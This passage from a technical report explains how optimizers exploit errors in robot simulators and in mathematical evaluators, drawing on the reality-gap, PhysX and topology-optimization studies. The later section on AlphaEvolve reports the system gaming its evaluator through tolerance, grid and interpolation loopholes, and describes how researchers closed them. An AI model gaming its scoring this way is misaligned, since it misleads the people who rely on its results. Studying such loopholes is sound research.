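The group prefers its own less powerful method, Chocolate, which assembles a controller from ready-made behaviors, such as moving toward a light or away from other robots, and rules for switching between them. Chocolate can't exploit the simulator's details as freely as a neural network, so the researchers expect it to score worse in simulation but lose less of that score on real robots. The press release calls this a working hypothesis and gives no scores. The comparison of neural networks is good evidence that a higher simulated score may bring no improvement on a real robot, but it doesn't by itself show that Chocolate performs better there.

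### Learning where a simulator fails

Chocolate's designers choose the restrictions before the search begins. In a 2013 paper, Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux described their transferability approach, which finds restrictions by experiment. It assumes that a simulator is accurate for some behaviors and not others, and that a few tests on the real robot can show which are which.

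During the search, the method runs some candidates on the real robot and measures how much each result differs from the simulation. A learning algorithm uses these tests to build a model that predicts, from a description of a simulated motion, how accurate the simulation is. The evolutionary algorithm then looks for candidates with both a high simulated score (high S) and a high predicted accuracy (small |G|).

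*20 Years of Reality Gap* (Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis, 2017) argues that learning where a simulator fails is easier than correcting it. Twenty experiments wouldn't be enough to add air resistance to a simulator that lacks it, but they might reveal which motions it gets wrong. Many exploits are also easy to rule out, such as robots that break apart at the joints and fly off at high speed. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) adds that small mistakes in a learned model of the simulator's accuracy often do little harm, because the search still relies mainly on the simulated score.

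On a four-legged robot, the simulated and real scores of the best candidate from an ordinary search differed by more than 100 percent. For high-scoring candidates found with the transferability approach, the difference was under 10 percent. The approach needed about ten trials on that robot, 15 on a wheeled robot in a maze, and 25 on a six-legged robot that had to walk with a damaged leg, even though the simulator modeled the leg as intact.

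According to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, the method's main drawback is that it can find only behaviors that perform similarly in simulation and reality. This favors slow, static gaits, in which the robot could stop at any moment without falling, over running and jumping. If the simulator predicts a fast gait badly, the method may reject it even though it works very well on the real robot. The method also discards candidates that would do better in reality than in simulation, as the policies trained with iGibson's physics did on Spot.

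Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis would like simulators to provide a confidence estimate with each score, so that a search could avoid doubtful predictions. They suggest running each candidate many times with slightly different parameters and measuring how much the score varies. They also suggest a shared database where users of the same simulator record what happened when they tried a behavior on a real robot.

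Varying the parameters, like domain randomization, can't reveal an error that is present at every setting. The scores will agree closely, and the simulator will report high confidence in an exploit. A database of real trials could catch such errors, but mostly for behaviors like those people have already tried. The transferability approach handles new behaviors better, because the candidates it tests on the robot come from the search itself.

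Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis write that more accuracy is always better, but their team had tried three physics engines without any notable gain. They doubted that a simulator would ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough for easy transfer. Two years later, Hwangbo's simulator with learned motor models was fast enough for training and accurate enough for the real ANYmal to get up after a fall, a more dynamic movement than a slow, static gait.

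## The case for cheap simulators as a source of new behaviors

The transferability approach can throw out fast gaits that would have worked on the real robot. People who hold the fourth position think this loss matters more than most researchers admit. They would use a rough simulator to generate strange candidates, try the promising ones on a real robot, and accept that many will fail.

Every behavior that works would score well in a perfectly accurate simulator, so accuracy can make a search miss good behaviors only indirectly. An accurate simulator is usually slower, so a search tries fewer candidates in it. It can also be harder to learn in, since an untrained robot may reach the limits of its motors before it discovers anything useful.

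### Walking without feet

The favorite example of this position is a six-legged robot in Paris. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, wanted a large collection of different gaits. They classified gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25, and had an evolutionary algorithm look for the fastest simulated gait of each type. One type required all six feet to stay off the ground the whole time, which the team assumed was impossible. The team recalls in *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, from LORIA, one of the laboratories involved, that the simulated robot flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows with its feet in the air.

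This gait looks physically possible. The legs still push against the ground, and the result was surprising because contact was defined as contact at the feet only. But Cully and colleagues don't report trying the gait on the real robot, which carried a depth camera on top to measure its speed and would have had to crawl on it.

Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case with a robot arm and a small box on a table. Ecarlat and colleagues used the same kind of search to find ways of moving the box to as many places as possible, and the arm learned to push it, grasp it and launch it into a basket. They then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected clumsy pushing, but the search found a fast sweep that struck the box and forced the gripper's fingers apart. The gripper then held the box firmly and could carry it around.

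Lehman and colleagues don't mention a trial of this on a real arm either, and here there is more reason to doubt that it would work. With the motor off, a real gripper's fingers may give way when knocked, or its gears may lock them in place. Whether the trick works depends on how stiff the simulated fingers were compared with the real ones.

In another of their stories, a mistake in a new version of the simulator disabled a simulated arm's main motor, so the arm could no longer turn directly toward distant targets. Evolution took five times as long as before, but it produced a solution in which the arm swung its elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, which turned the whole robot a little. Repeating this brought the arm to the target. A real arm could plausibly do the same if friction at its base were strong enough to resist the slow swing but not the fast one.

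Strange solutions also appear without a simulator. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers directly on small wheeled robots that had to find a light. Some robots backed into the light, and others spun toward it in loops. Spinning looked inefficient, but it worked at higher speeds than the textbook method and was less sensitive to differences between individual robots. An odd-looking result is therefore only weak evidence of an artifact.

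### Thirteen thousand gaits

Cully's group tested many other gaits on the real robot, and the project is the best evidence that a cheap simulator can supply useful ideas. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, is a quality-diversity algorithm, which looks for many different good solutions instead of one best solution. It keeps a table with one cell for each type of gait. The robot has six feet, and each foot has five levels of ground contact, so the table has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

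A controller for this robot is a set of 36 numbers that determine the rhythm and size of the leg movements. The program simulates a controller for five seconds, finds the cell that matches its foot contacts, and stores the controller there if it is faster than the one already in the cell. Then it copies a randomly chosen stored controller, changes some of the numbers, and repeats the process. After 40 million attempts, which took two weeks on one computer, the table held about 13,000 gaits. The simulator used an ordinary rigid-body physics engine and modeled an undamaged robot on flat ground.

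The researchers then damaged the real robot without telling it what was wrong. It predicted how fast each gait in the table would be by

predicted speed = simulated speed + correction.

The correction starts at zero for every gait. After each real trial, the program compares the measured speed with the simulated one and corrects its prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. One trial noticeably changed the predictions for about a tenth of the gaits in the table. In this report's terms, the robot estimates G from these trials and subtracts it from S. It next tries the gait with the highest total of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty, and stops once a measured speed is at least 90 percent of the best prediction.

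Cully and colleagues ran this 240 times on the real robot, 40 times for each condition. The table compares the median speed it reached with that of a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition of the real robot | Standard gait (m/s) | After adapting (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
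| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute. The simulator was badly wrong about a robot with two legs missing because it still modeled all six, but its collection included gaits that hardly used the missing legs.

Another experiment suggests that the variety of the collection mattered more than its simulated speeds. With a leg removed and 17 trials allowed, the full method reached 0.26 meters per second. Picking gaits at random from the collection and keeping the best reached 0.21. Searching the 36 numbers directly, without a collection, reached 0.04 at best. But the group ran this comparison in simulation to avoid wearing out the robot. The simulator used to build the collection also stood in for the real robot, with one leg removed and some noise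 added to the measured speeds, so any mistakes about friction or motors were present in both.

The real robot did encounter such differences. LORIA describes a demonstration for visiting scientists. The university had waxed the floor for it the day before, and a gait that the team had tested many times failed completely. The robot needed a few minutes of new trials to find one that worked.

The method fails when the collection lacks a suitable behavior. The group also tested it on a real eight-jointed arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, with 14 kinds of damage. For 12 of them, the arm got within 5 centimeters of the bin's center in every run. For the other two, it did so in only 60 and 80 percent of runs, because the collection lacked the postures it needed. Other researchers have since built similar collections for grasping and navigation. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills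 with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) reports that these helped robots cope with task requirements they had not encountered before.

This is good support for generating many candidates quickly in simulation and selecting among them by testing on a real robot. It is weaker support for the claim that the strange gaits work outside the simulator, because the robot tried only the few gaits that looked best at each point, and Cully and colleagues don't report how many of the 13,000 would have worked.

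### A humanoid too heavy to learn accurately

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (June 2026) argue in *Too Much of a Good Thing* that an accurate simulator can keep a policy from finding even an ordinary gait. Their position paper draws on work at Apptronik, which makes a large humanoid robot called Apollo.

When a walking policy sets a target angle for a joint, the joint behaves much like a spring, with a torque equal to a stiffness K times the distance to the target. Early in reinforcement learning, the targets are mostly random, so a light robot stutters. The stutter becomes a series of quick steps, and the robot soon learns to stand and walk.

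A heavier robot needs stiffer joints to hold itself up against gravity. Morgenstein and colleagues estimate that the stiffness has to grow in proportion to mass times limb length. If engineers enlarge a robot by a factor c in every direction, its mass grows as c³ and its length as c, so K grows as c⁴. The maximum torque of its motors, τ, grows only with their volume, as c³. Therefore

K / τ ∝ c.

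A robot twice as large needs joints 16 times as stiff, but its motors are only eight times as strong. A random target that would use half the small robot's torque uses all of the large robot's torque. More demanding targets all produce the same maximum torque, so the policy learns little from trying them. Softer joints would make learning easier, but a policy trained with them would transfer badly to the real robot.

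The accurate simulator is correct here. The torque needed to hold up a limb also grows as c⁴, so a large humanoid really does have less strength to spare. Engineers could shrink the random commands to stay within the limits, but the policy would then explore smaller movements.

Apptronik used two simulators. The team first trained a walking policy on a simplified Apollo with soft joints and no joint friction, delays or limits on torque and speed, while a second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in a detailed MuJoCo model checked against the real robot. This policy was rewarded for following the predicted poses. Only the motion passes from one simulator to the other, so the new policy has to work out how to produce it with realistic motors. If the first gait depended on impossible torques, the new policy shouldn't be able to copy it. The new policy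 ran on the real Apollo without further training.

The scaling argument is plausible, but the evidence for the remedy is limited. Morgenstein and colleagues describe one case, give no speeds or success rates, and don't compare the result with a policy trained in the detailed model from the start. That comparison matters more because they also write that policies trained in the detailed model transfer reliably. Even if the remedy works, it needs an accurate simulator for the second stage. Apollo also learned to walk normally, so the case provides little evidence about strange behaviors.

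### Exploring with the wrong simulator

A rough simulator may help even if none of its behaviors completes the task. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* that doing something informative with an object takes less precision than doing exactly the right thing. When a real robot runs a policy that pushes a puck in the wrong direction, it still collects data about how the puck slides.

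They tested this with a Franka robot arm that had to push a puck from the center of a surface to its edge. In a simulator with randomly varied friction, they trained one policy to do the task and 15 others to explore. Each exploring policy earned reward partly for the task and partly for behaving differently from the other 14. The policy trained for the task failed on the real arm. In six runs, they continued training that policy on the arm with data only from its own attempts, and the arm never learned the task. In six more, they also used data from the exploring policies, and the arm learned the task every time.

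If the two methods were equally good, a split this extreme would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time. But all six runs of each method apparently started from the same simulated training, so an unlucky starting policy could explain part of the difference. The same pattern appeared in two tests that used an altered simulator in place of reality. In one, a robot holding chopsticks learned to touch a hanging ball only when it used the exploring policies. In the other, an arm that hammered a nail learned faster and succeeded more often with those policies.

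Wagenmaker and colleagues also prove a theorem about when this should work. Suppose a task lasts H steps, with A possible actions at each, and a policy can earn at most 1 point per step. Let ε be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the simulator's probabilities for what happens next and the real ones. An older result guarantees that the policy that scores best in the simulator will, in reality, score within 2H²ε of the best possible score. One way to close the remaining gap is to run that policy in reality with some random actions, but in the worst case the number of trials needed grows as 2ᴴ.

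In the worst case, reality differs from the simulator only in states reached by a long sequence of correct choices, like the combination to a lock. The policy that performs best in the simulator never visits those states, and random choices almost never reach them. But the simulator models the sequence correctly, so a policy trained to explore in it can reach those states in reality and reveal the difference.

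The theorem guarantees that exploring policies, followed by random actions, need a number of trials that grows only as a power of H, provided that

ε ≤ λ / (64 d H A³).

Here d is the number of features needed to describe how the world changes, and λ measures how easily policies in the simulator can reach all of them. The proof assumes that such a description exists for both the simulator and reality, that the simulator's features are known, and that the learning method can represent the values it must estimate. The simulator and reality must also share the same situations, actions, rewards and starting point.

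This condition is much stricter than "inaccurate simulator" makes it sound. Because λ can't exceed 1/d by definition, ε has to be below about 0.00005 even for a tiny task with ten steps, two actions and two features. The older result then guarantees that the simulator's best policy scores within 0.01 points of the best possible score, on a task where the maximum is 10. So the theorem is about gaining the last 0.1 percent of the score, whereas the puck policy failed outright. The number of trials in the guarantee also grows as H¹⁶, which is far too many for any real robot. The puck experiment is better evidence for the method than the theorem, though it doesn't show whether a more accurate simulator would have made the extra exploration unnecessary.

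### How many strange behaviors are real

We can't tell from the stories about elbow-walking and forced grippers how often strange simulated behaviors work on real robots, partly because researchers may publish successes more often than failures. Suppose they try 100 odd behaviors on real robots and ten work. If they write up half of the successes but only one in 50 of the failures, readers will hear of about five successes and two failures, and will conclude that most odd behaviors work. The two best-known stories are even weaker evidence, because neither comes with a report of a trial on a real robot.

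There seems to be no published count of how many unusual simulated behaviors worked on hardware. The nearest is a grasping study, *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*, in which Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023) used quality-diversity algorithms to generate many different ways for three robots to pick up 32 objects. They tried 7,183 of these grasps on the real robots. All had succeeded in simulation, and 34 percent succeeded in reality.

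Many of the failures were the strange kind that make a good story. In some, the simulated gripper pushed part of itself inside the object to lift it. In others, it pressed on one side of the object to flip it up, then caught it in the air. Some grasps held parts of a padlock that existed only in its crude 3D model. The group doesn't say how many failures had each cause, and it didn't classify grasps as ordinary or odd, so the success rate for odd grasps could be well below the overall 34 percent. The robots also replayed each motion without adjusting it along the way, which probably lowered the overall rate.

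A 34 percent success rate is poor for predicting whether a particular grasp will work, but rather good for a source of ideas, because about 2,400 varied grasps worked. If a third of a simulator's grasps work and a robot can try eight, it has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one that works, assuming the results are independent. If only one in 100 works, the chance is 8 percent.

Filtering can considerably raise the share of simulated grasps that work on a real robot. When Huber and colleagues selected grasps that kept working under random changes to friction, object position and joint angles, 84 percent succeeded on a Franka arm, compared with 44 percent of unselected grasps. *Speeding up 6-DoF Grasp Sampling with Quality-Diversity* (2024) reports success rates of 95 percent for a two-fingered gripper and 72 percent for a robotic hand after similar selection, in tests on a couple of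 objects. Neither project reports how many working grasps the filter discarded, the loss that worries defenders of cheap simulators.

Cully's robot would be a good way to measure both. Each trial took about eight seconds, so testing 200 gaits drawn at random from the table would take less than half an hour of running time. If people marked which gaits looked strange before seeing the results, the trials would show whether those gaits fail more often than the others, and how many of the working gaits a stricter simulator or a filter would have rejected.

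## Does more computation remove an exploit, or only a repair of its cause?

A stricter simulator would presumably reject some of the gaits in Cully's table. Developers can make a simulator stricter by running the same method with more computation, such as shorter time steps, a finer grid or more solver passes, or by replacing the calculation that produces the false score. These two changes can affect a search very differently, and simple algebra sometimes shows why.

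### Twitching swimmers

Lehman and colleagues explain that Sims's swimmers gained free energy by twitching small body parts quickly, which let errors from Euler's method build up.

A weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be the weight's position and v its velocity, and suppose it naturally swings at frequency w (in radians per second), so that its acceleration is −w²x. With a time step of h, Euler's method calculates

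new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x.

Apart from a constant factor, the energy is v² + w²x². Putting the new values into this formula makes the cross terms cancel and leaves

new energy = (1 + (wh)²) × old energy.

A real spring without friction keeps its energy, but this one gains some at every step. On a graph of v against wx, the true motion is a circle. Euler's method moves along a tangent to the circle, so each step ends slightly outside it.

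If wh is 0.1, each step adds 1 percent to the energy, so 100 steps multiply it by 2.7. Halving the step reduces that factor to 1.65 over the same simulated time, but takes twice the computation. This helps if the motion stays the same, but a search can change the motion. If it finds a twitch that is twice as fast, wh is back at 0.1, and over the 200 steps the energy grows by a factor of 7.3.

Over a time T, the energy grows by a factor of about e^(w²hT), where w is the frequency of the twitch and h is the time step. A twitch that is 41 percent faster doubles w², which cancels the benefit of halving h. Since w² is stiffness divided by mass, a lighter part on an equally stiff joint vibrates faster, which may be why the creatures twitched small parts.

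The repair is to use the new velocity when calculating the new position:

new v = v − hw²x

new x = x + h × (new v).

This is called the semi-implicit or symplectic Euler method. It needs the same number of calculations, and many physics engines use it. The energy still isn't exactly constant, but the quantity

v² + w²x² − hw²xv

is, as one can check by substitution. The last term is never larger than wh/2 times the energy. So as long as wh is below 2, the energy can rise and fall within fixed limits but can't keep growing. The most it can reach is (1 + wh/2)/(1 − wh/2) times its starting value.

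| Method | Time step | Frequency | Energy compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | h | w | 2.7 times |
| Explicit Euler | h/2 | w | 1.65 times |
| Explicit Euler | h/2 | 2w | 7.3 times |
| Semi-implicit Euler | h | w | Never above 1.11 times |
| Semi-implicit Euler | h | 2w | Never above 1.22 times |

The first three rows cover the time taken by 100 steps of length h, with wh = 0.1, and the last two hold for any length of time. To match the fourth row over the same period, explicit Euler would need steps ten times shorter, and its energy would keep rising afterward.

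The semi-implicit method also becomes unstable once wh exceeds 2, which means fewer than about three steps per swing. At wh = 2.1, it multiplies the energy by about 3.5 per step. A developer can keep the search out of that range by capping the stiffness of the joints. With a step of 10 milliseconds, the method is stable up to about 32 swings per second. But this calculation covers only a passive spring. Muscles, drag and collisions follow other rules, so errors in simulating them could still add energy.

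More computation can also end the exploit if something else limits the twitch. Suppose drag in the water removes a fraction c of the twitch's energy per second. Explicit Euler adds a fraction of about w²h per second, so twitching gains energy only if its frequency w is above √(c/h). If c is 1 and h is 10 milliseconds, that threshold is 10 radians per second, or 1.6 swings per second. A step 100 times shorter raises it only tenfold, to 16 swings per second. If no joint can move that fast, the exploit is gone, but reordering two lines of code would have removed it without any extra computation. Sims instead switched to an integrator that shortened its steps when its estimated error grew, so a faster twitch would have led to shorter steps.

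### Steps that the search can lengthen

The soft robots in Cheney's project exploited the opposite arrangement, a simulator that took longer steps for smaller bodies.

A rough calculation shows what shorter steps would have done. A cell that falls at speed u can sink by as much as uh before the simulator checks for contact. If the engine then pushes it out like a spring of stiffness k, the push can add energy of up to

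½k(uh)²

that the body never had to supply. Halving every time step would cut this to a quarter. But the smallest bodies would still get the longest steps, so evolution would still have a reason to shrink them. Whether they kept winning would depend on how well larger bodies could move by ordinary means.

Of the three changes Cheney's group made, only the new rule for step length used more computation. The higher minimum body size restricted the search, and the extra damping at the ground absorbed energy that the contact calculation had added. Lehman and colleagues describe the three as one patch, so we can't tell which of them ended the exploit.

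### Cans thrown out of baskets

The twitching swimmers suggest that shorter steps help at least a little. But in the audit by Zhou and colleagues, extra solver iterations made the flying cans leave their baskets faster. Their program, SimuGuard, records every physics step of a simulated robot's attempt and flags objects that suddenly move faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. It can also replay the attempt exactly and change one setting shortly before the suspicious event. Five robotics engineers, who didn't know where the clips came from, judged 37 of 40 flagged events with cans and baskets physically implausible, and none of 20 comparison clips.

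The researchers focused on five tasks in the RoboTwin benchmark, all involving thin-walled containers. The main policy they tested, LingBot-VA, failed 44 of 260 attempts, and 40 of those failures contained an artifact. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations, which use the exact position of every object, failed in the same way. On the can task, 16 of 22 failed demonstrations contained an ejection.

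In most of the 300 poses the group tested without a robot, the can started deeply overlapping the basket. The table shows how PhysX's settings changed the result.

| PhysX setting | Cans thrown out | Exit speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| As in RoboTwin | 91% | 8.77 |
| Can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 |
| More solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 |
| Objects separate at 1 m/s at most | 65% | 1.36 |
| Objects separate at 0.1 m/s at most | 0% | 0.14 |

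The solver separates overlapping objects, and extra iterations made it do this faster. Shorter time steps might have a similar effect. If the engine removes a 21.5-millimeter overlap, the typical size in the recorded cases, in a single 4-millisecond step, the can leaves at about 5.4 meters per second. With a 2-millisecond step, it would leave at about 10.8 meters per second if the engine still removed the whole overlap in one step. Zhou and colleagues don't report trying shorter steps.

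When the researchers switched on more iterations a tenth of a second before the first ejection, 12 of the 21 recorded failures with the can became successes, compared with 18 when they limited the separation speed. But much of this may be luck, because a small change in the motion is often enough to avoid the false contact. When they left the physics unchanged and let the policy take over one second before the ejection, 10 of the same 21 attempts succeeded.

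The underlying fault was PhysX's threshold for treating a triangle as degenerate. Version 5.3.1 rejects a triangle if the square of twice its area, with lengths in meters, is no more than 2⁻²³, or about 0.00000012. A right triangle with two sides of 1.8 centimeters is small enough to be rejected. The distance calculation then stops early and can return points that aren't the closest ones, and the engine measures the gap from the wrong side of the basket wall. It adds the gap to the thickness of the piece of wall and reports the sum as an overlap. The can and the wall were typically 15 millimeters apart when this happened.

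PhysX's developers had lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶ in version 5.4.0, but RoboTwin still used the older version. When Zhou and colleagues fed 20 recorded false contacts to PhysX's contact code with the new threshold, all 20 disappeared, and four real contacts kept their depth. They then changed only the threshold in RoboTwin's engine and ran new attempts.

| | Original engine | Objects register contacts at shorter range | Corrected threshold |
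|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA successes, of 100 | 89 | 95 | 98 |
| Attempts with an artifact, of 100 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

The fall in artifacts is clearer than the rise in successes. Of the 83 starting arrangements that the original and corrected engines had in common, eight led to success only in the corrected engine and two only in the original. If the engines were equally favorable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time. The rise is clearer for a second policy, HyVLA, which went from 269 to 290 successes in 300 attempts, while its attempts with an artifact fell from 40 to 1. On 39 other tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded about as often in the corrected engine (719 of 780 attempts) as in the original (721).

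Limiting separation speed treated the symptom but had side effects. With the limit on throughout, LingBot-VA's success rate rose on the can task but fell from 18 of 20 to 10 of 20 on a task with a different object and a basket. HyVLA's success rate fell by about as much on that second task. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the limit changes the task itself, so for corrected scores they applied it only to the thrown object and only for 0.3 seconds around each ejection.

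Slowing the ejection in those short replays, without using the corrected engine, turned 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an artifact into successes and 10 of its 19 successes with an artifact into failures. Most of those new failures were on the can task, where a thrown can sometimes lands back in the basket. The artifacts therefore mostly hurt LingBot-VA, which had not been optimized to use them.

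An optimizer might not gain much from making cans jump on these tasks. Careful placement already succeeds 98 percent of the time in the corrected engine, so a policy that made cans jump and relied on chance for the landing would rarely score higher. If the task were to send the can as far as possible, a launch at 22 meters per second would be very attractive.

Five policies also ranked in the same order in the corrected engine as on a real robot, apart from one tie, whereas HyVLA ranked first in the original engine and fourth on the robot. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because HyVLA had only one fewer success in the corrected engine than the next policy up (94 against 95), and it succeeded in 98 percent of 200 further runs.

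Correcting the threshold did not remove PhysX's other faults. In one standard test, when a heavy cube lands on a light one, the cubes really overlap by up to 32 millimeters, and the light one shoots out at 63 meters per second with either threshold. On another benchmark, PhysX's GPU code also reports false contacts with thin walls, but the threshold does not cause them. On a third, some objects stick to an open gripper or pass through it.

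Another kind of repair would be to rule out overlap. Rigid IPC, a research simulator, guarantees that no step ends with two objects intersecting, so it never has a large overlap to remove. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 13 difficult contact scenes and found no object moving implausibly fast. MuJoCo also passed all 13, although it gives no such guarantee. Rigid IPC's guarantee, like the limit on the semi-implicit spring's energy, holds whichever motion the search picks. But it covers only overlap, so the simulator could still get friction or motors wrong.

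### Checkerboards

An optimizer that designs solid parts can exploit a simulator even when nothing moves. In topology optimization, a program divides a block of material into small squares called elements and makes each one solid or empty, usually to find the stiffest part for a given weight. With the simplest elements and no added restrictions, the optimizer often fills large areas with a checkerboard of alternating solid and empty squares, where the solid ones touch only at their corners.

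A real part built like this would have almost no stiffness, because a corner has no width and can't carry a load. With the simplest elements, the program calculates movement only at the four corners of each square and assumes that the edges stay straight. Two solid squares that meet at a corner share that point, so the program treats them as firmly joined and misses the weakness.

To find the size of the error, suppose the whole checkerboard stretches evenly, so that every solid square is under the same stress. The two solid squares that meet at each corner pull on it equally hard in opposite directions, so in the calculation every corner stays where the even stretch puts it. Each solid square then carries as much stress as it would in a solid sheet. Since half the squares are solid, the program calculates that the checkerboard is exactly half as stiff as the solid sheet in every direction.

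According to the Hashin-Shtrikman bound, a standard result about composite materials, a sheet that is half holes and equally stiff in all directions can have at most a quarter of the solid sheet's stiffness. So the program assigns twice this maximum to a pattern that would fall apart.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the squares, so a finer grid doesn't weaken the exploit. If the engineers make the grid twice as fine, with four times as many elements, and run the optimizer again, it can build a finer checkerboard, and the program will still calculate half the stiffness of a solid sheet.

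Refining the grid exposes an old checkerboard. If the design stays fixed and each solid square is divided into many smaller elements, the program can calculate how the material deforms around the corners, and the calculated stiffness slowly falls toward zero. An engineer who only re-scored the old design this way would conclude that refinement had removed the exploit, but a new search on the finer grid, with each small element free to be solid or empty, would produce another checkerboard.

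Better elements deal with the cause more directly. They add a point in the middle of each edge, so the edges can bend. In a checkerboard, a mid-edge point lies between a solid square and an empty one. Nothing balances the solid square's pull on that point, so the point moves, the square relaxes, and the calculated stiffness drops below one half.

Better elements reduce the checkerboard's false advantage, but whether they reduce it enough depends on how stiff the program makes an even gray area. Most programs let each element have a density ρ between 0 and 1 and give it ρᵖ times the stiffness of solid material. A high p discourages gray, half-solid areas that nobody could manufacture. With p = 3, an even gray area of density ½ gets only one eighth of the full stiffness. A checkerboard could lose most of its false advantage and still be stiffer than that, so better elements reliably prevent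 checkerboards only when p is low enough. They also need more computation per element.

A common remedy is a filter, which averages each element's density with its neighbors' within a fixed distance. A pattern that alternates from one element to the next then blurs into gray, so the optimizer can't use it on any grid. The filter restricts the search, as the frequency limit did for the robotic fish, without making the calculation more accurate.

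The filter is useful even with perfect elements. Without it, a finer grid usually produces more and thinner bars, because a structure with finer detail often really is stiffer for its weight. A more accurate program would therefore confirm the score of these thin bars. The fault is in the objective, which doesn't penalize bars that are too thin to make.

### Scores that can be exact

Some optimizers search for mathematical objects instead of physical ones. A formula then defines the score, and a computer can sometimes calculate it exactly. In S = R + G, R is the formula's true value, and G comes only from rounding, tolerances and shortcuts in the program. Exact calculation couldn't have removed the ETH fish's exploit, because fluttering scores well in a fluid model without a wake, however precisely a computer solves it.

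AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how much a search can gain from small errors in a mathematical score. It keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites the better ones, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs each new program and scores its output. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved it on several. The paper also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the evaluator.

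One kind of loophole arose when the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the program checks it on a grid with spacing δ. The function −sin²(πx/δ) passes because it is zero at every grid point, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. If the developers halve δ, a function that oscillates twice as fast passes again, just as a faster twitch can exploit a shorter time step. A finer grid removes the loophole only if something limits how fast the function can oscillate.

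Another example asked how few triangles a network can contain when lines join a given share of its pairs of points. Plotted against that share, the true minimum is a curve made of arches. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, each giving one point on the graph. The evaluator connected these points with straight lines and measured the area below, with a smaller area scoring better. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the arches as possible, which made the measured area smaller than the area under the true curve. The researchers noticed because mathematicians had already solved this problem, but on an unsolved one the score could have looked like a discovery.

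Asking for 1,000 points instead of 100 would not have been enough, because AlphaEvolve chose where to put them and could have left the same wide gaps. The researchers instead used the fact that the true curve never falls from left to right and never has a slope above 3. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area below all of these lines. That area can be too large but never too small, so any remaining error counts against the candidate. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct answer.

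Tolerances caused a similar problem. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, writes in *math discovery at scale* that the first evaluator used too loose a tolerance for equal distances. A search could exploit this by placing four corners within a millionth of one another, because their distances from any fifth corner would then differ by at most a millionth. Making the tolerance a thousand times stricter would only require the search to place them a thousand times closer together.

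Georgiev and colleagues prevented this by dividing the error in the distances by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so that crowding the corners together made the score worse. AlphaEvolve then found polygons in which every corner had three others at the same distance, but none in which every corner had four. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, they required every contact to lie inside a box of fixed size. Otherwise AlphaEvolve could have used nearly parallel cylinders, for which small numerical errors matter a great deal.

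Ordinary optimization software also exploits tolerances. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) explains that these programs typically let a solution break each constraint by about one part in a million, and tend to use this allowance to improve the score. Some of the project's new packing records beat the previous ones by about that much, so the allowance alone could have produced them. The researchers tightened the tolerance to one part in 100 million, then adjusted the solutions until they met every constraint with no tolerance in standard computer arithmetic. They note that this still doesn't prove the solutions are valid, because standard arithmetic rounds.

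Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing numbers as fractions. When a fraction can't express a value, as with most logarithms, a program can borrow the idea behind interval arithmetic and calculate an upper and a lower limit, then use whichever makes the claim harder to satisfy. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) combines these methods with a fast search for a low upper limit on ω, which measures how quickly the effort of multiplying two tables of numbers must grow with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote the search program, and each run took about five hours in ordinary arithmetic. The researchers then rounded the final solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly, replacing each logarithm with a fraction that made the claim harder to satisfy.

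With this division of labor, only the search's best candidate needs the slow, exact check. The search can still waste time on rounding errors, but a result that depends on them will fail the check. The check doesn't help find candidates, because a test for exactly equal distances would reject almost every polygon without showing which came closest to passing. Georgiev and colleagues found that scores that change gradually often guide the search better.

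For a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that can get around the corners of a corridor, the researchers accepted a somewhat lower score in return for certainty. Standard software for intersecting shapes accumulated errors that were hard to control, so they divided the sofa into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor for the whole journey. This guarantees a volume of at least 1.81, compared with their estimate of 1.84. Two earlier designs had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77, so the new sofa appears to be larger even at its guaranteed volume.

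In another problem, making the test exact narrowed the search. The aim was to arrange points and lines so that as many points as possible lie exactly on lines, which ordinary arithmetic can't test reliably. Georgiev and colleagues therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines whose slopes and intercepts are fractions. AlphaEvolve soon rediscovered one of the main known constructions, but some arrangements can't exist on such a grid, so the search couldn't have found them.

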